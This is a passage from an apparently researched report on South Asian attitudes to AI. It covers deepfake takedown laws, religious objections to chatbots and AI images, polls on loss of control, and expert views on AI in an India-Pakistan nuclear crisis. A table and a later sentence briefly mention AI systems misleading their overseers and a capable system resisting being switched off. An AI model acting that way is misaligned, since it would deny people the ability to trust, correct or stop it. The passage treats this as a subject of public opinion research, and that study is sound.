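Governments have a good argument for acting quickly. A fake that shows a candidate withdrawing on the eve of polling will have misled voters before a judge can hear the case, and a sexual image does more harm with each new viewer. Police have also used the laws against people who made such fakes. In January 2024 Delhi police arrested a man over a deepfake in which he had put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body.

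But Indian officials also remove material that has nothing to do with AI. They have two routes, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets them block content on specified grounds. Under Section 79, they can send notices that put a platform's safe harbour at risk if it keeps unlawful content up. The Supreme Court set safeguards for Section 69A blocking in 2015, including written reasons and a chance for identifiable users to respond (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Section 79 notices mostly go through Sahyog, a home ministry portal with far weaker safeguards. Officials used Sahyog to send over 2,300 orders to 19 platforms in the year to October 2025 (The Wire, 2026).

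Human Rights Watch found that many of the posts blocked on X in early 2026 were satire or came from opposition politicians. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reports that the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices that police inspectors had sent to X. One concerned a video of a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other concerned a video of pilgrims blocking a highway. Police said the second video promoted violence. Gupta said police should act against people who spread hate and leave those who report it alone. Because the same video can warn some viewers and provoke others, a police inspector is poorly placed to decide alone whether to block it.

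Singh also reports that Meta restricted over 41,000 items in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. That total must include fraud and abuse as well as criticism, and Meta's figure does not separate them.

AI satire is harder to judge. In September 2025 the opposition Congress party posted a video, marked as AI-generated, in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream. The Patna High Court ordered its removal. Viewers knew the scene was invented, so the objection was to disrespect, not deception. A deepfake rule that also protects leaders' dignity can easily end up banning satire about them.

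Indian courts have not settled the matter. The Karnataka High Court upheld Sahyog in September 2025. The comedian Kunal Kamra then told the Bombay High Court that even ordinary policemen were ordering takedowns (Benwal, 2026, *'Ordinary Policemen Directing Content Take Down'*). In July 2026 the Supreme Court halted these and similar cases in the high courts while it considered the government's request to hear them together.

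The government has meanwhile moved both to tighten its control over platforms and to make takedowns more transparent. Draft rules from March 2026 would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories or lose safe harbour, and the ministry may bring in that requirement separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Raises Concerns Over India’s Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) objects that this would expand the executive's power over platforms. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in December the ministry advised platforms to show users the takedown notices against them. This would address one of the critics' main complaints, but the advice doesn't cover orders under Section 69A. If the draft rule passed, platforms would have to follow this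 advice too.

Pakistan has also used PECA, the law that protects victims of fake sexual images, against critics. In January 2026 a court sentenced the human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha to ten years in prison under the law for social media posts. In Bangladesh, the Centre for Governance Studies, a research institute in Dhaka, traced 1,436 cases against 4,520 people, including 451 journalists, under the former Digital Security Act between 2018 and 2023. The writer Mushtaq Ahmed died in custody in 2021 after nine months in jail for posts about the government's handling of the pandemic.

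New AI policies give little protection against this. CNTI reviewed eight AI proposals from five South Asian countries. Five dealt with synthetic content, but only two, from India and Sri Lanka, touched on freedom of expression.

Rules can give victims the powers they need without also making it easy to silence critics. WITNESS accepts very short deadlines for child abuse material and intimate images, but wants platforms to notify users and let them object before removing most other content. Under such a system, a woman in Lucknow could still have a fake nude of herself taken down in two hours, but a platform would have to let a cartoonist respond before removing a cartoon that a minister disliked.

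## Religious views of AI

Religion affects South Asian views of AI's dangers in three main ways. Believers may doubt a chatbot has the authority to answer religious questions, or think an AI-made likeness goes against their doctrine. Some Muslims also connect AI with the Dajjal, the deceiver whom Islamic tradition expects before the end of the world. Most of the evidence comes from statements by clerics, religious bodies and scholars, and from two small interview studies from Bangladesh. It shows what people object to and why, but not how many agree, and it covers Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs much better than the region's Christians.

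### Chatbots and Islamic law

A Muslim who is unsure what religious law requires can ask a mufti, a scholar qualified to give a legal opinion, or fatwa. Fazal explains in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* that a fatwa is not binding. But it carries more weight than ordinary advice because the mufti interprets scripture on God's behalf. The medieval jurist al-Qarafi compared the mufti to a translator who conveys his patron's words to people who do not understand them.

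Hameed, who teaches Islamic law in Islamabad, thinks AI may assist muftis but not replace them. If a woman with diabetes asks whether an insulin injection breaks her Ramadan fast, a mufti can consider her age and health, and may give her a different ruling from the one he gave her neighbour. Hameed points out in *Considering the Circumstances of the Fatwa Seeker* that people in the subcontinent ask muftis of their own sect. But a chatbot could also ask the woman about her health and sect, so a mufti's attention to circumstances is not enough reason to rule out a chatbot.

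In *Limits and Regulations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Lahore scholars Mubeen and Al-Azhari (2026) consider AI permissible in principle and accept it for teaching and research under human supervision. They reject independent religious verdicts by AI because responsibility in Islamic law depends on reason, awareness and intention, which they think AI lacks. Better software would not remove this objection. Their quotations from other institutions need checking, since several web links in the article carry a tag that ChatGPT adds. *Neo Ijtihad*, an opinion piece in Bangladesh's *Financial Express*, similarly treats *ijtihad*, the independent reasoning that jurists apply to new questions, as a moral duty for which the jurist is accountable.

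Neither Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises the government on religious matters, nor Darul Uloom Deoband, an influential Indian seminary, appears to have ruled on AI itself. Foreign rulings do reach the region. Egypt's fatwa office has declared that AI programs are not a credible source for explaining the Qur'an, according to ProPakistani's *Fatwa Issued Against Use of AI for Quran Tafseer* (2026). The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, to which Pakistan and Bangladesh belong but India does not, has its own body for Islamic law, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. The academy's council discussed AI in Doha in May 2025, which led to *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

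Chatbots also make mistakes about religious law. A language model produces likely text, so unless it looks up the source, it can write a verse or a saying of the Prophet that sounds right but does not exist. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a test of legal reasoning across seven schools of Islamic law, in which the best model was 68% correct and had a 21% rate of hallucination, or invented content. Jana (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, observes that Muslims around the world increasingly ask chatbots questions they once took only to qualified scholars. Such mistakes can therefore reach many people. Newer models will probably make fewer of them, but Mubeen and Al-Azhari would not be satisfied even by a chatbot that never misquoted a verse.

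In an experiment described in *God says we are right!* (2026), Muslims said they distrusted AI on religion and preferred scholars' answers, but they preferred the AI's when they did not know who had written each answer. The study also found serious faults in the AI answers, which many participants failed to notice. Their stated distrust may still have been sensible, because a person who can't check a ruling has good reason to rely on a scholar's training and reputation, even if a chatbot writes more pleasantly.

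Some families check religious material together. In *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults from Bangladeshi Muslim families, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks and religious schools. One woman's family shared a picture of a Qur'anic verse in a group chat, then noticed mistakes in the verse and suspected that AI had made the picture. Another woman regularly adjusts her mother-in-law's video feed to show reliable preachers. Older relatives often remained the authorities on religion, while younger ones judged whether a clip or picture was genuine.

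### Sikh and Hindu chatbots

Sikhs regard their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as their living Guru, so misquoting it is a grave matter. In August 2025 the SGPC, the elected body that manages major Sikh shrines, wrote to the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and other tools. The Tribune reported that the SGPC had received complaints from India and abroad that such tools got scripture and history wrong. Asia Samachar's *‘Sikh GPT’ raises alarm after inaccuracies found in Gurbani content* (2026) reports serious errors in an app made to answer questions about Sikhism.

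The SGPC has since formed an eight-member committee on AI. One member argues in The Tribune that apps with Sikh names offer little extra protection because they run on the same models as other chatbots, and wants Sikhs to deal directly with the companies that make those models. Other Sikhs also see benefits in AI. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sikhism* (2024) describes how it could translate scripture and help preserve historical texts.

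Hindu chatbots often speak as a god. In early 2023 a Google employee in Bengaluru launched GitaGPT, which imitates Krishna and greets users with "What troubles you, my child?" The Quint reports that it draws on *Bhagavad Gita As It Is*, a translation and commentary by the founder of the Hare Krishna movement. Hindus read the Gita in many ways, so a bot built on a single commentary presents one school's interpretation as Krishna's own words.

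Three of five Gita chatbots told users that killing was acceptable if it was their duty, according to Madhyamam's *AI chatbots don Lord Krishna, advise condoning violence*, which cites the technology site Rest of World. The advice draws on the Gita, in which Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a war against his own relatives, but the chatbots turned counsel for one warrior on a battlefield into general advice. Other users have found such apps comforting. Tabla describes a man who consults a GitaGPT every week and felt that it knew him.

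*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 15 practising Hindus in Bangladesh, many of whom saw both benefits and risks in using AI for religion. One man said that caste rules forbid him to touch certain scriptures because he is not a Brahmin. He asks a chatbot about them instead and calls this a "loophole". A woman who knew little about scripture uses AI to find verses that apply to stress at work. Chatbots can therefore weaken religious authority, which some believers resent and others respect.

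Several participants complained that AI presents one version of Hinduism as the whole religion. When a woman asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, it described the god Rama instead. A man who asked about caste was told that it depends on a person's qualities and duties, an idealised account that did not match what he saw in Bangladesh. Another participant found a Gita chatbot's answers confident but generic. He said that in the Gita, Krishna has known Arjuna through many lives, and that no software can know a user that way.

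### Likenesses and minds

In May 2025 the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee posted a 25-minute video about Sikh history with AI-generated animation of the Gurus. The video presented the Gurus as heroes, but the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh authority, and the SGPC objected to it, according to the OECD's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* (2025). The SGPC had already banned all films and animations of the Gurus and their families, as The Free Press Journal's *SGPC Slams YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Over His AI Video On Sikh Gurus* reports. A hand-drawn video would also have broken that ban. Rathee removed the video, although he told followers that many viewers wanted it to stay, according to ThePrint.

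Among Muslims, the objection to likenesses is much broader. A well-known saying of the Prophet warns of severe punishment for people who imitate God's creation by making pictures. *The Islamic Ruling on Realistic Images Created by AI*, a British fatwa by Miah, applies the ban to AI because the picture results directly from the user's instruction. South Asian clerics have long disagreed about similar technologies. Darul Uloom Deoband declared photography sinful in 2013, but many Indian Muslims called the ruling out of touch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will anyone heed an Indian fatwa against photography?*. Madhyamam's *Income from dancing, unnecessary photography on social media ‘haram’* reports that a meeting of about 200 scholars of the Jamiat Ulama-i-Hind, another Indian Muslim body, condemned income from photography only when the photography was "unnecessary". Scholars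 who followed Deoband's reasoning would probably reject most AI portraits, while those who followed the Jamiat's could accept useful ones.

Such rulings can also change. Fazal describes a twentieth-century Deobandi mufti who first held that using a loudspeaker invalidated a prayer. He later permitted loudspeakers, though he still discouraged them.

Most Hindus use images of gods in worship, so they do not consider it wrong to make one. One man whom Das and colleagues interviewed liked AI pictures because they can help a devotee visualise a chosen deity during meditation. But an image of Rama with white skin upset him, because the *Ramayana* describes Rama as dark. He also thought that a video or chatbot in which a deity answers on demand "borders on blasphemy", since devotees earn such an encounter through years of discipline. These objections come from knowing the tradition well, and a viewer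 who had never read the *Ramayana* might see nothing wrong with a white-skinned Rama.

Realistic video makes the offence worse. Another participant used to laugh with friends at false Krishna quotations on Instagram. Now that AI shows Krishna speaking them, he feels he would be laughing at the god. Others described videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't share them. One woman called this exploitation, saying devotion should rest on love, not fear.

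The idea that engineers intrude on God's role as creator by making minds is much less prominent in the region, where writers more often deny that AI has a mind. *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026), an essay in the Indian magazine The Week, argues that AI is not an intellect because it has neither intention nor moral duties. The essay also objects that AI turns creation into data, which strips things of their place in a divine order. Mubeen and Al-Azhari would agree about intention but treat AI as a tool, lawful unless people use it for harm. They could welcome an accurate, well-supervised chatbot, but the essay's objection to turning creation into data would still apply to it.

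### The influence of religious rulings

Clerics can affect technology policy, especially in Pakistan. In July 2026 Mufti Taqi Usmani, one of the country's leading scholars, declared cryptocurrency trading forbidden while the government was promoting it (Waje, *Pak cleric declares cryptocurrency 'haram', issues fatwa*, 2026). Within days the official in charge of crypto policy was seeking clarification (Dunya News, *Crypto chief seeks Fatwa clarification on digital assets*, 2026). A fatwa from Usmani against a particular use of AI could put similar pressure on ministers.

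Religious bodies can also support what a government already wants. The Associated Press' *Pakistan's top cleric says use of VPNs is against Islamic laws* (2024) reports that the Council of Islamic Ideology condemned virtual private networks, which let users get around censorship, while the interior ministry was seeking to ban them. After criticism, the Council said the technology was not un-Islamic in itself.

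### AI and the Dajjal

In the *hadith*, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet, the Dajjal is a one-eyed impostor who appears near the end of time, performs wonders and claims to be God. Jesus then returns and defeats him. *The Dajjal in Islamic Prophetic Tradition* explains that scholars disagree about whether the Dajjal is a literal being or a symbol of deception and corruption.

Writers connect the Dajjal with AI in different ways. The blog post *Is AI Evil?* (2026) quotes a question that circulates online in Urdu written in Latin letters, "kia ai evil ha?", and discusses AI resurrecting the voices of the dead. Hayat's fatwa, *The Relationship Between Dajjal and Modern Technology*, is more cautious. Asked whether the Dajjal will use such tools, Hayat replies that nobody knows whether the Dajjal's feats will be miracles or the work of technology. *AI And The Dajjal Consciousness*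 (2025), a MuslimMatters essay from outside the region, argues that Muslims need sound religious knowledge to resist convincing falsehoods.

Some end-times preaching relies on AI. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, described accounts that used AI images and cloned voices to promote Muhammad Qasim, a Pakistani man who says God speaks to him in dreams. The accounts posted hundreds of videos on TikTok, YouTube and X, according to VOA. They announced the coming of the Mahdi, the guided leader whom many Muslims expect before the end of time. The campaign used AI to spread prophecy, which is not evidence that the preachers identified AI with the Dajjal.

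No survey shows how many South Asians link AI to the Dajjal. Belief that the end times are near is common, at least in Pakistan. When Pew surveyed Muslims in 2011 and 2012, about six in ten in Pakistan and three in ten in Bangladesh expected the Mahdi to come in their lifetime. But Pew did not ask about AI, and people can expect the Mahdi without linking AI to his coming. The posts and fatwas show only that some people make the link and that some believers ask about it.

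| | Dajjal tradition | Secular warnings of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | False wonders win followers for an impostor | Fakes mislead the public, or AI systems mislead the people who oversee them |
| Loss of agency | People surrender their judgement to the deceiver | People can no longer correct or stop AI systems |
| Cause | A deceiver whom God permits as a test | Faulty design, misuse or a race between developers |
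| Remedy | Faith, prayer and sound religious knowledge | Testing, security and limits on development |
| Human responsibility | To resist the deception when it comes | To prevent the catastrophe |

Muslims who take literally the prophecy of the Dajjal, a false messiah, can't expect a treaty to prevent his coming. They may still support rules against deepfakes, because they believe people are answerable for deceiving others. Some religious writers also have concerns about misuse similar to secular ones. In *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence*, published by a British Islamic organisation, Jordão is less concerned about AI going rogue than about a few people, or one man, using it to carry out catastrophic plans. Limits on who may control powerful AI would address that danger whether or not the man was the Dajjal.

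### Religiosity and attitudes to AI

No survey in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh appears to have tested whether more religious people see AI differently, and studies from elsewhere have mixed results. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) analysed students' attitudes to AI in personnel management. Among Muslim students, greater religiosity had an estimated effect of −0.24 (standard deviation 0.18), where a negative number means a more anxious attitude. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, there is about a 91% chance that the effect is negative, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The students were also judging AI as a manager, so their attitudes may not carry over to AI that deals with scripture.

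*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American paper, summarises two studies on how religion relates to AI and automation. In one, thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI. The other, which used data from 68 countries, suggests that exposure to automation may make people less religious. If so, a survey that found more enthusiasm for AI among less religious people could not show whether the enthusiasm or the lower religiosity came first.

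A useful survey in Pakistan would have to compare more and less observant Muslims, since nearly everyone there is Muslim. It would also need to separate religiosity from age and education, because older people may be both more observant and less familiar with chatbots. It should ask about religious uses separately from AI in general, because a farmer in Punjab may want AI to diagnose his wheat but not to tell him how to pray.

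## Loss of control, nuclear crisis and extinction

Many urban Indians agree that AI is a serious danger when an interviewer suggests it, but there is little sign that they raise loss of control themselves. No published national poll appears to have asked Pakistanis or Bangladeshis about AI taking control, or anyone in the region about human extinction. Experts from India and Pakistan have studied how AI could make a nuclear crisis between the two countries harder to contain.

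### Polls on severe dangers from AI

At least four polls with Indian respondents have covered severe or large-scale dangers. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports an Ipsos question about rogue AI. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* covers a survey by the research firm Forrester. Ipsos' *Attack of the drones* includes a question on digital technology and democracy. GZERO Media reported the most recent poll, which Public First conducted in June 2026 with more than 18,000 people in 15 countries.

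| Poll | What people judged | Result in India | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, forecasts for 2023 | Whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year | Well above average | Average of 27% in 34 countries |
| Forrester | Whether AI poses a serious threat to society | 45% of respondents in the largest cities | Australia 36%, Singapore 28% |
| Ipsos, world affairs | Whether the digital revolution will "undermine and destroy" democratic freedoms | 81%, up 9 points in a year | Average of 59% in 30 countries |
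| Public First, June 2026 | Main concerns for the next five years, and whether AI will make society better or worse | Third most positive of the 15 countries | Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns |

Only the Ipsos question on rogue AI comes close to covering loss of control. In the forecasts for 2025, the average share who feared it was 35%, the same as a year earlier (Ipsos, 2024). The rise of about eight points therefore came between the forecasts for 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT was spreading worldwide. Ipsos changes its list of countries slightly from year to year, which may account for part of the rise.

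People can understand "rogue AI" in different ways. Ipsos called the 35% surprising because fear had not risen after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed millions of computers. This was an ordinary software failure in which no AI system escaped human control. If the pollsters connected it with rogue AI, some respondents probably did too. Others may have thought of *Enthiran*, a hugely popular 2010 Tamil film in which a robot turns on its maker and builds an army of copies.

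Even so, rogue AI ranked well below other fears in the same series. On average, 49% thought nuclear conflict was likely in 2025. In the forecasts for 2026, Ipsos (2025) found that between 46% (Japan) and 76% (Indonesia and Singapore) expected AI to lead to many job losses. Even Japan's figure was well above the previous year's average for rogue AI. In India, the share expecting job losses rose by 3 percentage points over the year.

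The Indian figures of 45% and 81% need more caution. Indian online panels tend to agree with statements of all kinds, and that habit could explain Forrester's 9-point gap between India and Australia. The 81% is also hard to reconcile with the roughly 80% of Ipsos's Indian panel who said that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 61% would have agreed with both. They might believe that AI will bring great benefits and still damage democracy, but some probably agreed out of habit. The sample behind the 81% probably also excluded villagers, since Bricker (2023) described the Indian sample for an earlier Ipsos survey on world affairs as urban.

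Public First's poll gives the best evidence that people in many countries worry about AI taking control. Job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". But GZERO does not give the share of respondents with this fear, either overall or in India. At an average of 1,200 people per country, Indians would be only about one in fifteen respondents. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports from the same poll that people in Asia and emerging markets were far more optimistic about AI than people in the West. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the international result to India, although optimists can fear a takeover too. Public First did not survey Pakistan or Bangladesh.

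### The World Risk Poll

The World Risk Poll has much better samples but a much vaguer question. Gallup conducts it for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and then asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

*Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses the 2019 wave of the World Risk Poll, which covered 154,195 people in 142 countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) covers 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Both give averages for South Asia as a whole.

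| South Asia | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly harm | 33% | 36% |
| Mostly help | 31% | 31% |
| Neither, no opinion or don't know | 36% | 33% |

Opinion was almost evenly divided in both waves. Among people who took a side, 52% expected harm in 2019 and 54% in 2021. The worldwide figure for 2021 was 42%, so South Asians were more pessimistic than average. Neudert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people in South Asia were much more likely to see AI as beneficial, which contradicts their own figures. The foundation's summary lists South Asia among the regions where more people expected harm than help, but a later chapter describes opinion there as about even.

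The rise from 33% to 36% may be chance. Neudert and colleagues give the margin of error for a share *P* in a sample of *n* people:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*P* × (1 − *P*) ÷ *n*)

The minimum sample for each country in 2019 was 1,000 people. In a sample of that size, a result of 34% has a margin of error of 2.9 points. The margin for a change between two such samples is √2 times as large, or 4.2 points. The region's margin depends mostly on the Indian sample, because Neudert and colleagues weighted each country by its population. If India's samples were close to the minimum size, a rise of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

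Because of the weighting, the regional figures are also a poor guide to opinion in India's neighbours. Pakistan has about 13% of the combined population of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. If the share of Pakistanis expecting harm had risen by 20 percentage points, a weighted average for the three countries would have risen by less than 3 points. The same rise in Bangladesh would have added less than 2.

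People could have answered "mostly harm" for reasons other than fear of a takeover, such as expecting a robot to take their job. The description of machines deciding things "on their own" may have made people think of films, especially in 2021, when only 31% of South Asians had used the internet in the past month. This could help explain why the poll found more pessimism than later surveys, such as Pew's in 2025, in which only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited.

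Another question in the 2021 poll was about a more everyday loss of control, riding in a car without a human driver. Worldwide, 65% of people said they would not feel safe, and 27% said they would. The share who would feel safe was no higher than 45% in any country, so reluctance to hand over control to a machine was common everywhere, including in the South Asian countries surveyed. But people can distrust driverless cars without believing that AI threatens humanity.

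Religious people were also less hopeful about AI. Worldwide, 32% of those who said religion was important in their daily lives expected AI to help, compared with 48% of those who said it wasn't. Differences between countries account for some of this gap. In East Asia, only 17% called religion important and 57% expected AI to help, which raises the worldwide figure for the less religious. But the United States had a similar gap within its own population, where the figures were 25% and 43%. The foundation makes its data public, so researchers could make the same comparison within India, Pakistan or Bangladesh.

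The poll's results on this question are now old. In October 2025, *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang et al., 2025) still had to use the 2021 wave, from the year before ChatGPT came out.

### Suggested and unprompted fears

When a poll question mentions a specific danger, it is easy for people to agree that the danger is real. They only have to decide whether AI could get out of control, and saying no takes some confidence about a technology that experts disagree about. An open question such as "What worries you most about AI?" is harder because people have to think of an answer themselves. Most name one or two things, usually from their own lives or recent news.

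Suppose 1,000 people in Pune answer both kinds of question. When asked whether AI might one day escape human control, 450 say yes. When asked for their greatest worry about AI, 400 say jobs, 250 say fraud, 300 can't think of anything and 50 give other answers, including 20 who mention a takeover. Headlines could then put the share of people afraid of losing control at either 45% or 2%. Some of the 45% may have said yes for reasons unrelated to computer science, such as a belief that a great deceiver will appear before the end of the world. The 2% would leave out people who take the danger seriously but think about their jobs more often or feel silly talking to a stranger about robots.

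No survey in the region appears to have published both prompted and unprompted results for the same people. The prompted figures for India are fairly high, but the unprompted evidence is limited. GZERO's phrase "described scenarios" suggests, but does not confirm, that people answered Public First's question in their own words. In Indian newspapers up to October 2024, fewer than 15% of the articles that reported a harm can have mentioned loss of control.

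### AI in a nuclear crisis between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war between them could kill tens of millions of people. AI could make such a war more likely even while it remains under human control. Suppose gunmen kill Indian soldiers in Kashmir and India moves aircraft towards the border. A fake video shows a Pakistani general ordering his crews to prepare their missiles, and crowds in Delhi demand a strike. Then a cyberattack shuts down a Pakistani radar. Pakistani commanders may have only minutes to decide whether the radar has broken down or India has begun an attack.

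Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio (2025) edited *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*, a report on how experts see such dangers, for BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear risk. The British government funded it. In July and August 2024, BASIC sent an online questionnaire to 109 specialists, of whom 44 replied: 20 Pakistanis, 13 Indians and 11 people from outside South Asia. They worked in universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, so their answers don't represent public opinion. BASIC or its contacts already knew many of them, which may have narrowed the range of views.

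The experts rated 11 technologies from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive) for their effect on preventing crises and on managing them. They could skip technologies they didn't know well. The table gives average scores for the four uses of AI and, for comparison, three other technologies.

| | Preventing crises: Indian / Pakistani / other experts | Managing crises: Indian / Pakistani / other experts |
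|---|---|---|
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 / 2.6 / 2.5 | 3.1 / 3.1 / 3.0 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 / 3.1 / 3.4 | 3.4 / 3.5 / 3.3 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 / 2.9 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 3.2 / 3.5 |
| AI for command, intelligence and surveillance | 4.0 / 4.0 / 3.8 | 3.8 / 4.0 / 3.7 |
| Quantum technology for command, intelligence and surveillance | 4.5 / 4.6 / 4.6 | 4.7 / 4.2 / 4.8 |
| Missile defence | 4.1 / 3.1 / 3.7 | 4.0 / 3.3 / 3.8 |
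| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 / 2.3 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 2.5 / 3.2 |

All three groups thought AI for information warfare, including deepfakes, would make crises harder to prevent. AI for command and surveillance scored close to the middle of the scale. That average could hide opposite effects. Better surveillance can show that the other side is not preparing to attack, but it can also help find the other side's missile launchers, and a government that fears losing its launchers has a reason to use them early.

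Repussard and colleagues report that Pakistanis rated almost all the technologies much more negatively than the other groups did. This is true of missile defence, hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, in which India is ahead, but not of AI. Across the four uses of AI, the Indian and Pakistani averages differ by less than 0.2 points, both for preventing crises and for managing them. The groups are too small for fine comparisons, since an average would move by 0.3 if just one of the 13 Indians changed a score from 1 to 5. Still, there is no sign in the survey that experts in the two countries disagree much about the dangers of AI.

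The Indian and Pakistani experts each thought the other country was more advanced in using AI for information warfare, which happened with none of the other technologies. Repussard and colleagues suggest that governments like to show off missiles but not propaganda tools, so each side mostly notices the other side's propaganda tools. The experts also tended to see more mature technologies as more disruptive. Missiles that carry several warheads did not fit that pattern, and with only 11 technologies, it may reflect which technologies happened to be mature, rather than maturity itself.

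BASIC then held unofficial talks between Indians and Pakistanis from the nuclear policy community, in Bahrain in November 2024 and Istanbul in February 2025. In Bahrain, one participant argued that their country's quantum computing threatened nobody because it was for defence against cyberattacks. A participant from the other country replied that the same technology would make cyberattacks more powerful. Each side tended to assume that the other knew its intentions were peaceful, an assumption that is especially dangerous in a crisis.

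The Istanbul talks led four Indian and Pakistani scholars to propose several safeguards:

- Extend the two countries' 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, so that it also bans cyberattacks on nuclear command systems.
- Discuss AI and cyber risks on the hotline between the two armies' heads of operations.
- Have each country declare that humans will keep control of military decisions in which AI plays a part.
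- Set up an unofficial joint working group of technical experts and policymakers.

Some participants thought declarations on human control were politically unrealistic unless the five established nuclear powers acted first. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the five powers had no common rule. India says it develops new weapons with China in mind, so a limit that reassured Pakistan could also leave India more exposed to China.

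BASIC published the study in April 2025, and weeks later India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. During the fighting, a deepfake made Pakistan's military spokesman appear to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The two countries' heads of military operations agreed on the ceasefire over their hotline, which supports the proposal to use it for new risks. The experts scored the risks before the conflict and may now rate deepfakes or drones differently.

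There is almost no evidence on what the public thinks about the risk of AI contributing to a nuclear war. Ipsos found that about six in ten people across 30 countries saw a threat from AI-based defence systems, but they may have been thinking more of drones than of nuclear command. Any government that wanted public support for safeguards would need to find out whether ordinary people in India and Pakistan have ever connected AI with nuclear war.

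### Why people may not raise loss of control

People may not mention loss of control because they reject the danger, because they have never heard the argument for it, or because they accept it but worry more about nearer harms. These explanations predict different survey results.

| | People reject the danger | People have not met the argument | People worry more about nearer harms |
|---|---|---|---|
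| Asked whether AI could escape control | Most say no | Many don't know, and others guess | Many say yes |
| Asked for their main worries about AI | Few mention it, even among well-informed people | Few mention it, except among well-informed people | Jobs or fraud come first, even among well-informed people |
| After hearing the argument | Most still say no | More say yes, and more mention it later | Many say yes, but their main worries hardly change |

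The best evidence that Indians dismiss severe danger from AI is their optimism about it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* lists India among six emerging economies where people consistently trust AI more and think its benefits outweigh its risks. The difference between emerging and advanced economies remains after adjusting for age and education. But someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think a disaster possible. Dismissal is also hard to reconcile with Forrester's survey, in which 95% of urban Indians knew about AI and 45% of those in the largest cities called it a serious threat to society. Even if respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements had raised that figure from 30% to 45%, 30% would still be too high for a public that dismisses severe danger altogether.

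About four in ten Indian adults told Pew that they had heard or read nothing about AI, so they can't have rejected an argument about it or ranked it below other worries. Some will have seen films about rebellious robots, but few are likely to know why researchers think people could lose control of real systems. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 19% of South Asians answered "don't know", the highest share of any region. Chitral Today's *Around 85% Pakistanis Unfamiliar With AI Tools, Survey Reveals* (2026) reports that 52% of highly educated Pakistanis used AI tools in early 2026, compared with only 8% of the less educated. The headline overstates this, since people can know about ChatGPT without using it, but the 8% figure suggests that most less-educated Pakistanis have had little contact with AI.

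More contact with technology won't necessarily make people more afraid. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 26% of people with internet access worldwide expected AI to do mostly harm, compared with 32% of those without it. But Futurism mentions research in which trust in AI fell as people learned more about it. Both findings could be right. A student in Lahore who uses a chatbot for her homework learns that it is useful, but not why a far more capable system might resist being switched off. To find out whether the argument about loss of control changes minds, researchers would have to explain it to a random half of their respondents and compare the two halves' answers.

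The evidence from Indian cities best fits the explanation that people worry more about nearer threats. City dwellers often agree that AI is dangerous, but other troubles seem to matter more to them. The fears for 2026 that Ipsos highlighted in India included a major terror attack, a recession, crime or danger in people's own neighbourhoods, public unrest and illegal immigration. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* describes a 16-country survey in which nearly all Indian respondents were worried about how organisations handle their data. More than half of Ipsos's Indian panel thought AI could replace their role within five years. These surveys covered different people, and most of the questions suggested the worry to respondents. No respondents had to choose between an AI takeover and fraud or lost work, so the order of these fears is likely but not proven.

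The silence about loss of control probably has different explanations for different people. Most online, urban Indians who have heard warnings about AI seem to worry more about nearer harms. Many villagers in India, and most people in Pakistan and Bangladesh, have probably never heard the argument. The conclusion about Pakistan and Bangladesh rests on how few people there use the internet or AI tools, because no poll has asked them about loss of control. Some people in all three countries surely think the danger is nonsense, but there is little evidence that this is the main reason for the silence.

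## Whom people trust to regulate AI

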